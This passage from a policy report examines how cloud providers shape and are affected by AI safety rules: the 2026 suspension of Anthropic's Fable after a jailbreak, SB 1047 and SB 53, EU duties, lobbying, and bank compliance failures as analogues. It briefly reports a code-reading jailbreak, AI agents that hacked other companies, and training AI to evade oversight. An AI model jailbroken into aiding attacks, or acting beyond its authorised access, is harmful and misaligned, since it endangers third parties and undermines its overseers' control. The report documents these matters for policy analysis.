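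Amazon was one of several influences on the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had become worried that Anthropic was giving Mythos to more foreign organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China.

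Experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities.

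### What the government ordered

The companies and officials broadly agree on when the order came, but not on the warning Anthropic received. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

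Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order didn't ban American citizens from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was American, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

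Lutnick addressed the directive to Anthropic, not to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so what a cloud company had to do would have depended largely on who ran the model. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later version, distinguishes between models on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and those that Google manages, and describes a version on Microsoft's platform that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic could presumably switch off a model it runs itself without the cloud company's help, but would need Google to stop serving one that Google runs. The published times for the June shutdown don't distinguish between Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms.

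The directive's legal basis was doubtful. According to IAPS, it relied on controls meant for military intelligence and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner". It was unclear whether this covered people who used the model remotely without receiving its weights. Under BIS's 2014 opinion, such use wasn't an export. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied immediately, so no court had decided the question before the controls ended.

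The speed of the withdrawal shows how much easier it is to stop a hosted model than to find a hidden training run. The government knew which model it wanted to restrict and needed only one company to act. Anthropic left its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so a cloud company could have kept much of its Claude revenue if customers switched to those models.

### How the controls ended

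Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that access returned on 1 July.

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Politico reported during the talks that the two sides were working on a way to judge when a jailbreak was dangerous enough to require action. That would be a big improvement on the June process, in which Anthropic had to guess what standard it had failed to meet.

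### The GPT-5.6 delay and Microsoft's response

Weeks after the Fable order, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 models. According to *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI first gave access only to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July it was releasing the models to the public.

Microsoft resells Claude and OpenAI's models, so it had a direct interest in both episodes. Even so, Brad Smith said the government was right to act on the Fable concern, though he objected to its use of export controls. He said the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that this made it impossible for businesses to plan.

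Microsoft supported the government's aim but criticised its method, as it had with the customer-identification rule. This time Smith also defended an intervention that had already taken a product off the market, which is more convincing than supporting regulation in the abstract. But Fable was back online when he spoke, and it was Anthropic's product rather than Microsoft's. His complaint was still reasonable. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

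An administration official told Axios that future models at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. A cloud company that builds data centres years in advance would find it very hard to plan around this requirement without knowing what tests a model had to pass or how long approval would take.

### Safety or rivalry between states?

These measures often use the same legal powers for different purposes.

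| Measure | Main danger | Whom it restricts | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rival states obtain chips or steal model weights | Chip buyers in most countries | Rivalry |
| GAIN AI Act | China gets scarce chips before American buyers | Companies selling chips to China and similar countries | Rivalry |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign adversaries use American technology for weapons, hacking or surveillance | Foreign users and their providers | Mostly rivalry |
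| November 2026 rule | Chinese companies rent chips they can't import | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Rivalry |
| Fable and Mythos order | Someone jailbreaks a model to carry out cyberattacks | All foreign nationals, including allies | Mostly safety |
| GPT-5.6 delay | Probably misuse of a powerful model | Anyone the government hadn't vetted | Probably safety |

The Senate sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act list training AI systems that evade human oversight among the dangerous uses it addresses, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office. But the Senate bill would cover such training only by customers from the four countries of concern, so an American company could train the same system on the same chips without a licence.

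The Fable order had a similar mismatch. An American criminal can do as much harm with a jailbreak as a foreign one, yet the order legally restricted only foreigners. It worked as a general safety measure because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from everyone else. If cloud providers and developers get better at verifying nationality, a future order like it could leave the model available to millions of Americans.

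## How have cloud providers tried to shape AI safety laws?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have accepted several voluntary agreements about the AI models they build, but they or their trade associations have usually opposed laws that would make cloud providers check on customers. The best-documented case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down those customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law California passed a year later imposes no such duties on cloud providers. The public record doesn't show that the providers' objections caused either outcome.

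### The channels of influence

| Channel | Example involving a cloud provider |
| --- | --- |
| Direct lobbying | Google opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it |
| Trade associations | CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, asked Newsom to veto the bill |
| Technical standards | Amazon, Google and Microsoft employees help write the standards for the EU's AI Act |
| Voluntary commitments | All three companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023 |
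| Campaign money | All three have committees that donate to federal candidates |
| One federal law | Lobbyists for all three reportedly backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Investment decisions | Amazon paused work on a Seattle office tower in 2018 while the city debated a tax |

Standards get little public attention but can decide what a law means in practice. A company that follows the EU's official standards for high-risk AI systems is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the 143 members of the committee writing those standards came from companies or consultancies. Engineers who build these systems know what is feasible, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards, but they may also prefer tests their employers' products already pass.

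Campaign money is hard to connect to AI safety. American companies can't give their own funds to candidates for federal office, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft have political action committees that collect donations from employees. These committees support many politicians, and the companies also care about taxes, privacy and government contracts.

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban would have blocked state laws without putting a federal safety law in their place, although a single national law would also spare companies from following 50 different ones. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

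The Seattle dispute shows how a company can use an investment as a bargaining tool, although it did not involve AI. Amazon paused planning for the tower while the city council considered taxing large employers to pay for housing and homelessness services. The council nearly halved the proposed tax and passed it, then repealed it within a month as businesses campaigned against it. A cloud provider could make a similar threat about a data centre, though there is no well-known case of one cancelling a data centre over an AI safety law.

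### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill was mainly about developers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or other critical harm, and hire outside auditors.

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* was about whoever operated the computers. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

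- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing power;
- log the IP addresses from which the customer managed its account, with dates and times;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request; and
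- be able to shut down promptly any machines training or running the customer's models.

This clause was closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than the federal rule of the same year was. It applied to both American and foreign customers, so it would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, and it didn't cover customers who rented only a few servers. But an operator had to report a training run only if the attorney general asked. The clause also didn't specify when an operator should use its power to shut a customer down.

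The bill's definition of a computing cluster left a gap. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the machines had to be joined by a fast network and have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. At 34% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days. At the same utilisation, 38,000 H100s could do so in 90 days, but that cluster would have been less than half the size needed for the clause to apply, unless the state measured speed in a number format in which the chips run much faster. A hyperscaler might still have been covered, because the definition counted all the connected machines, not only those one customer rented.

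The fines for operators were small, at most $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. On a $246 million contract for 38,000 H100s, the first fine would have been about 0.02% of the price, compared with up to twice the price under the federal proposal. California's attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to comply, which a large provider would probably have feared more than the fine.

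An earlier version of the bill could have cost cloud providers much more. As of June 2024, it required operators of computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, with exceptions for public bodies, universities and non-commercial research. That would have interfered with the individually negotiated deals providers use to compete for frontier developers. The final text didn't include the requirement, and it is unclear who persuaded the legislature to drop it.

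### Who objected to the cloud clause?

Industry's main criticism was that the clause was intrusive. In September, CCIA (2024) and other business groups told Newsom that the customer checks and "kill switch" would violate customers' privacy and security, and could drive them away from American cloud companies. They also objected that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but amendments in June had already changed "deploy" to "train". The change matters to providers because they can see a customer assemble a large training cluster much more easily than they can guess what the customer will do with the finished model.

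The shutdown requirement was also narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The bill would have required cloud providers to keep their existing ability to cut off a customer, but it wouldn't have required them to use it.

NetChoice (2024), in another joint letter, made a better argument about the $100 million threshold. The bill calculated a model's cost from the average market price of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate their own prices, so nobody knows exactly what the average is. The 90-day run on 38,000 chips uses about 82 million chip-hours, so it would cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.22 an hour. If the price fell far enough, a developer could use more than 10^26 operations and still be exempt. The Assembly committee had also noticed this and thought the legislature might eventually have to change the figure.

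Some critics of the clause had no cloud business to protect. The EFF (2024), a digital civil liberties group, worried about the personal information that operators would keep for seven years. It also thought the bill was unclear about how state officials could demand records or the shutdown of a model. In June the committee listed the EFF as a supporter if the bill was amended. The final text partly addressed the privacy concern by letting corporate customers give company contact details instead of an employee's.

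Anthropic also objected to the customer checks, although its cloud providers would have had to carry them out. Anthropic (2024) said in July that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. They made many of the changes it wanted, but Anthropic wrote in August that they hadn't addressed its concern about the checks. It thought the remaining burdens were probably manageable if the state applied the law sensibly. The August letter doesn't explain the objection, but Anthropic may have wanted to keep its own plans private or to avoid trouble for its investors Amazon and Google.

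The three hyperscalers were much less visible. None of them appears in the committee's June list of opponents, though several of their trade associations do. Google later registered its opposition to the bill as written, according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer found that Amazon and Microsoft were either lobbying against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that were, but cautioned that members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade group says. A company can therefore benefit from a trade group's campaign without having to defend each argument publicly.

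### Did the objections cause the veto?

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He mentioned companies "providing the computing power" when he described the bill, but he didn't criticise the duties it would have given them or warn that customers would leave.

His main reason was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules to be based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

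The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, so industry may have influenced Newsom on the general design of the law. But many people outside the cloud industry also opposed the bill, including investors, academics and some members of Congress. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged recent improvements in an August letter but said substantial problems remained in how the bill was constructed.

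Newsom didn't accept all of industry's arguments. CalChamber (2024) and its allies had argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Newsom replied in effect that California might well need to act alone, especially if Congress didn't act.

There is no direct evidence that the cloud clause was the deciding factor in Newsom's veto. It was a small part of a controversial bill, and removing it would have left the size threshold and everything else he criticised. Newsom could have cared about the cloud industry without saying so, since a governor doesn't have to list every reason for a veto.

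### Why did SB 53 leave cloud providers out?

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has no counterpart to the cluster clause. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise certain safety concerns.

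Cloud providers don't appear to have had the clause removed from SB 53, because it was never a prominent part of that bill. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 53, the bill protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The committee had received no timely opposition. Wiener added the developers' transparency duties later, after an expert group convened by Newsom published its recommendations. Legislators then made further changes to address opposition concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the bill already focused on developers.

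Earlier lobbying may still have mattered, because Wiener had lost one bill and had good reason to leave out anything that would bring back its opponents. He could also have decided that transparency from developers was more important, or followed the experts' advice. Public statements don't establish why the clause was left out.

California's case for regulating cloud providers had become stronger by the time Newsom signed SB 53. In 2024, opponents could reasonably say that the federal government was already working on customer checks. President Trump had since revoked the order behind the federal reports on AI training, so neither California nor the federal government had a rule that gave it a second source of information about American developers.

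CalCompute might eventually compete with commercial clouds for some customers, but its most likely users are researchers and start-ups. CalCompute wouldn't help the state learn what OpenAI was doing on Oracle's machines.

### The EU regulates the model's developer

In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not one that rents out computers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

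A cloud provider that only rents out the machines has none of these duties. Amazon has to comply as a developer if it trains a general-purpose model and sells it in Europe, but if Anthropic trains the model on Amazon's chips, Anthropic has to comply instead.

The Act still affects cloud providers through their contracts. Developers of the most capable models must protect the model and its "physical infrastructure", even if someone else owns the building. Anthropic can't guard Amazon's data centres, so it needs Amazon to promise good security and provide evidence of it. But Amazon doesn't have to tell the European Commission if it suspects that a customer is hiding a training run.

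Google and Microsoft tried to reduce the duties on developers while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. TIME reported in 2023 that both had argued for putting the strictest requirements on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, instead of those that build general-purpose models. A bank that used a Microsoft model to assess loan applications would then carry more of the burden. This served Microsoft's interest as a developer but was less helpful to its cloud customers. The request didn't succeed, and the final Act regulates both groups.

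In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show they were complying with its AI Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google said it would sign despite its concerns that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

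Signing the code was a modest concession, because the duties it covers were already law and a company that refused to sign would have had to prove compliance another way. Signing is stronger evidence that the three companies wanted to sell models in Europe without a dispute than that they wanted strict rules.

### How much do they spend on lobbying?

Companies in the United States must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The spending figures here come from press reports on those disclosures, Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

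| Company | July–September 2023 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $4.3m | Not given |
| Oracle | $3.2m | Not given |
| Google | $3.0m | Usually over $3m a quarter |
| Microsoft | $2.3m | At least $2m |
| Nvidia | Not given | $2.2m |
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 | $2.1m |
| OpenAI | Not given | $1.5m |

The large cloud companies were already spending millions on lobbying before AI safety became a major political issue. Anthropic's spending has quickly risen to about Microsoft's quarterly minimum. Google and Microsoft also spent more in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Companies wanted to influence rules on data centres, open models and the release of new models after the government's order against Fable.

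In Europe, Microsoft and Amazon each spent about €7 million a year on lobbying and Google spent €4.5 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Analyse* (2025), which reports research by two campaign groups. Amazon's spending had risen by €4.3 million since the groups' previous study. The whole technology industry spent about €151 million.

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, from taxes to children's safety. The American figures also exclude lobbying of state governments, such as the campaign against SB 1047. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular measure, or whether its lobbying succeeded.

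Cost doesn't limit how much a hyperscaler lobbies. At $2 million a quarter, Microsoft would spend $8 million a year, about 0.004% of its annual cloud revenue. It could easily spend ten times as much to stop a rule that threatened its business. It would probably have more trouble gaining a politician's trust or giving a good reason why a rule is unnecessary.

### What the three companies wanted in 2026

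Google published a fairly detailed plan for a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which industry would fund and the government would supervise, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this body that it had followed the rules. Audit firms would review each developer once a year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own procedures. The government wouldn't get a general power to block releases.

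Anthropic, by contrast, wanted a new agency with the power to stop the release of a model posing a significant risk of catastrophe. Google's approach would be faster and more predictable for developers, but the audit might find nothing wrong with a company that perfectly followed a weak procedure.

Microsoft's most detailed position was still its 2023 blueprint, which proposed licensing powerful models and the data centres that train them. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies' plans and described only Microsoft's as regulating data centres. Brad Smith's complaints about the Fable order are consistent with that blueprint, but Microsoft hasn't shown that it would accept detailed duties for its cloud business.

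The researchers chose the five most vocal companies for the comparison, and Amazon isn't among them. When Andy Jassy warned officials in June, he didn't propose a law. Outsiders have to judge Amazon's position mainly from its trade associations and what it signs.

### Testing agreements and the White House accord

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reported that the companies would supply versions with reduced or disabled safeguards so the centre could test the models' capabilities. This testing could reveal dangers before the public gets access. But the agreements cover the companies' own models and don't require Google or Microsoft to report what their cloud customers are training.

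The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September, also concerns companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
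2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the system.

The Trump AI accord is one page long, voluntary, and sets no penalties or timetable, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

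Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Neither company is reported to have given a reason. They may have disliked the text, wanted more time or not been asked. Bezos may not have been the right person to sign for Amazon, since Jassy runs the company. The chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing.

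The accord does not require companies to check their cloud customers, so the missing signatures do not amount to a refusal to regulate clouds. As model developers, however, Amazon and Microsoft avoided a public commitment that several of their competitors made.

### Cloud interests and developer interests

A company that rents out chips and builds models can have conflicting interests in the same law. A duty to check customers would cost Google's cloud business money and might annoy its customers, but it would barely affect Gemini, which Google trains itself. The checks might even help Google's model developers if information about rivals reached them. A duty to test models before release would delay Gemini but leave the cloud business free to rent out the same chips.

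One way to separate these interests is to compare the companies' positions on measures that fall on different parts of their business.

| Measure | Who has the duties | Binding? | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce's 2024 customer-identification rule | Cloud providers | Yes | Objected | Its trade group NetChoice objected | Objected |
| SB 1047 | Developers and cloud providers | Yes | Opposed directly or through a trade group | Opposed unless amended | Opposed directly or through a trade group |
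| EU code of practice | Developers | No, but it helps show compliance with a binding law | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| May 2026 testing agreements | Developers | Voluntary | Not part of them | Signed | Signed |
| White House accord | Developers | No | Didn't sign | Signed | Didn't sign |

The companies resisted the two measures that put duties on cloud providers and were more willing to accept those that applied only to developers. But the two they resisted were also the only ones that would have created new binding duties. They may have objected to policing customers, to binding rules in general, or to faults in those particular proposals.

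Cloud providers' positions on SB 1047 are especially hard to interpret because the bill would have affected both their model development and their cloud services. Google would have had to assess and audit its own models, which was probably a bigger burden than keeping records about a few very large cloud customers, so we can't infer much from its opposition about its view of the cluster clause. Amazon had less at stake as a developer in 2024, but it had invested heavily in Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated.

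Microsoft's proposed data-centre licences are the best evidence that a hyperscaler might support duties for cloud providers. But Microsoft could obtain a licence more easily than a new competitor could, which is why critics suspect that large companies support some rules out of self-interest.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or law ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. A technology company that asks for AI rules might therefore want to burden its rivals. It might also hope that a mild rule will prevent a stricter one, or it might be worried about the dangers of AI.

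There is some evidence that cloud providers' concern about AI safety is real. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amazon raised the Fable jailbreak with the government despite owning part of Anthropic. Yet NetChoice, a trade group that included Google and Amazon, opposed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in a letter quoting research that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Google and Amazon may not have agreed with that claim.

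Evidence that companies want to burden their rivals is mixed. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether relaxing competition law for joint safety work, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested, would strengthen the largest firms. An industry-funded regulator like the one Google proposed could also favour its biggest contributors. But Google's plan applies to releases of significantly more capable models, so it would not cover most small developers.

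According to Transformer, large companies opposed SB 1047 because its requirements were aimed at them. A start-up that spent $20 million on training a new model would have been far below the bill's $100 million threshold. This explanation is more convincing than the argument made by the Chamber of Progress, a trade group partly funded by Amazon and Google, that the bill would entrench the largest developers. If that were true, Amazon and Google would have had a reason to support the bill.

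Cohere has criticised its larger competitors' recent calls for regulation, and Pielemeier and colleagues cite its post *Who gets to define the rules for AI* as part of the pushback. Cohere is still open to some regulation. It joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios (2023) that he welcomed the government's early interest but thought companies that sell to businesses needed different rules from those that serve consumers.

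Cohere also stands to gain from distrust of the hyperscalers. It advertised its independence in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), noting that it hadn't taken billions of dollars from a technology giant. Gomez has since warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, 2026). Cohere is a Canadian company that sells an alternative to American AI, so it benefits if governments believe him. That doesn't make him wrong, but his criticism needs the same scrutiny as the proposals from Google and Microsoft.

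The timing of some agreements fits the idea that companies want to prevent stricter rules. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements a day after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight, including reviews of models before release. But companies rarely negotiate such agreements in a day, so negotiations may have begun before the report. The September accord also gave companies a voluntary system after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and according to its text, legislators could later turn its measures into law.

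If the accord delayed stricter rules, Amazon and Microsoft would benefit without having signed it, so their absence doesn't show that they wanted a stronger law.

Companies may also want regulation because the current system is unpredictable. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after the order against Fable, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that the government's improvised interventions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. A cloud provider that spends billions on data centres has a similar reason to want clear rules, even if it is not particularly concerned about AI safety and has no rival to hurt.

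Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thinks lobbying explains why the United States has so few enforceable AI rules. But she also told the Financial Times that the industry had "resoundingly lost" its attempt to get Congress to block state laws, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026). That defeat, and the fact that SB 53 is in force, suggest that the largest technology companies can't reliably get the laws they want.

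## How could rules work when the provider's interests run against them?

Governments have decades of experience making companies police their paying customers, mostly in banking. Since the 1970s, American banks have had to keep records on customers and report some of their transactions to the government. Some banks neglected this work to save money, and others dropped lawful customers to avoid trouble. A law that relied on cloud providers could fail in either way.

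### What makes a good gatekeeper?

In his 1986 article *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed when governments should enforce the law through third parties. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who won't approve false accounts, for example, can stop a company from using them to sell shares. Kraakman gave four conditions for such enforcement to work.

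| Kraakman's condition | Banks and money laundering | Cloud providers and frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties on wrongdoers don't deter enough serious misconduct | Launderers hide their identities and often live abroad | Plausible for secret or foreign developers, or for harm too large for a developer to pay for |
| Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act | Launderers pay fees like anyone else | Providers earn rent and resale fees, and some own shares in the developer |
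| Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Partly, because launderers can look for a laxer bank | Only if the developer has no data centres of its own |
| The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost | Disputed | Cheap for counting operations, unproven for recognising dangerous training |

The third condition is the hardest for cloud providers to meet. Google and Meta can train models without an outside provider, and a developer that rents needs only one lax provider with enough chips. The first condition is also debatable, because a government can easily find and fine a company as well known as OpenAI.

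### How TD Bank neglected its job

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain the controls that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. Senior executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred yearly budget increases even as the bank's profits and risks grew, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

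TD's anti-money-laundering programme looked adequate on paper, but its software excluded most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank didn't monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. It added no new warning patterns to the software from at least 2014 until late 2022, although it introduced services such as the payment system Zelle during that time.

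Three criminal networks moved over $670 million through TD Bank. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing it. TD also told branches to stop filing internal reports on some suspicious customers, and it let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

Federal regulators and TD's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, but the bank postponed or cancelled the projects that would have improved it. A cloud provider could similarly run a workload classifier on only a small part of its machines and truthfully tell the government that it had one.

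The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. Prosecutors sought the maximum for the first time against TD Bank, according to the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. They counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, about 3,590 days, for a maximum of roughly $1.8 billion. A 20% reduction for partial cooperation brings that to $1.44 billion, very close to TD's criminal fine of $1.43 billion. The bank also forfeited $452 million and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Including other regulators' penalties, the total was about $3 billion, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement*.

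A daily fine is easier to impose than a fine for each violation, because prosecutors only have to show that the monitoring didn't work, without finding every transaction it missed. But a fixed amount would have little effect on a hyperscaler. A fine of $500,000 a day comes to $182.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual cloud revenue, so a daily fine for cloud providers would have to rise with their size.

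A limit on growth might be more effective. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also capped the total assets of TD's American retail banks at $434 billion. A similar order could stop a cloud provider from installing more AI chips until its monitoring worked. When demand exceeds supply, such a limit would cost the provider far more than extra compliance staff.

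### How other banks dropped lawful customers

Bankers call the opposite failure "de-risking". Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from a small charity that sends money to Somalia, and spends $5,000 a year checking its payments. The bank loses $2,000 a year even if the charity is honest. Closing the account ends that loss and avoids a small risk of a very large fine.

In 2013, Barclays said it would close the account of Dahabshiil, a money-transfer company that many Somalis abroad used to support their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two companies later settled. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that sent money to Somalia, after its regulator criticised its controls. The bank had handled a large share of such transfers from the United States, so families who had done nothing wrong had fewer ways to receive money for food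 and rent.

A cloud provider is unlikely to drop OpenAI to avoid an expensive check, because OpenAI is too valuable a customer. It would be more tempted to drop a university or foreign start-up that rented just enough chips to require one. A high compute threshold would exempt most of these smaller customers from the check. The law could also let a customer prove its identity once and reuse the result with other providers, which would make small accounts cheaper to keep.

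### Where the comparison with banks fails

The United States has more than 4,000 banks. They and other financial companies, such as money transmitters and casinos, file over four million reports of suspicious activity a year. Officials can't investigate most of these reports. Only a few companies can host a frontier training run. They might report dozens of very large jobs a year, so a competent regulator could examine every one.

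The customers are also much larger. TD could have lost all three criminal networks as customers without noticeably reducing its profits. TD failed mainly because it wouldn't spend enough on monitoring. Oracle depends so heavily on OpenAI that it would have a strong reason to protect OpenAI even if monitoring were free. A bigger compliance budget would have solved much of TD's problem but would do little about Oracle's.

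Banks have clearer signs to look for than cloud providers do. They must report cash transactions over $10,000, and regulators publish lists of suspicious behaviour based on thousands of criminal cases. Nobody has a similar record of dangerous training runs. A provider can count the operations in a run, but a run of 10^26 operations may be harmless and a smaller one may be dangerous. If a government punished providers for failing to recognise danger, they would probably file a lot of useless reports to protect themselves.

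### Which remedy for which failure?

| Failure | Remedy | Who proposed it for cloud providers | Closest thing already tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider under-reports | Random inspections and outside audits | Heim and colleagues | Bank examinations |
| The provider colludes with a customer | Protection for whistleblowers, and separation of functions | Heim and colleagues | Rewards for reporting money laundering |
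| The provider wrongly suspends a customer | Legal protection for careful providers, and quick appeals | Heim and colleagues, for appeals | American banks' protection when they report customers |
| Customers move abroad | Common international rules | Egan and Heim | The Financial Action Task Force |
| A company designs a service to fall outside the rule | Definitions based on what a company does | Egan and Heim | American rules on money transmitters |
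| The provider discloses selectively | Signed chip records sent straight to the regulator | Heim and colleagues | Nothing on this scale |

### Random inspections and outside audits

Heim and colleagues want governments to spot-check providers, and they suggest that providers might need a licence, as operators of other critical infrastructure do. In a spot check, an inspector would visit a data centre and compare the provider's reports with its allocation records, bills and power use.

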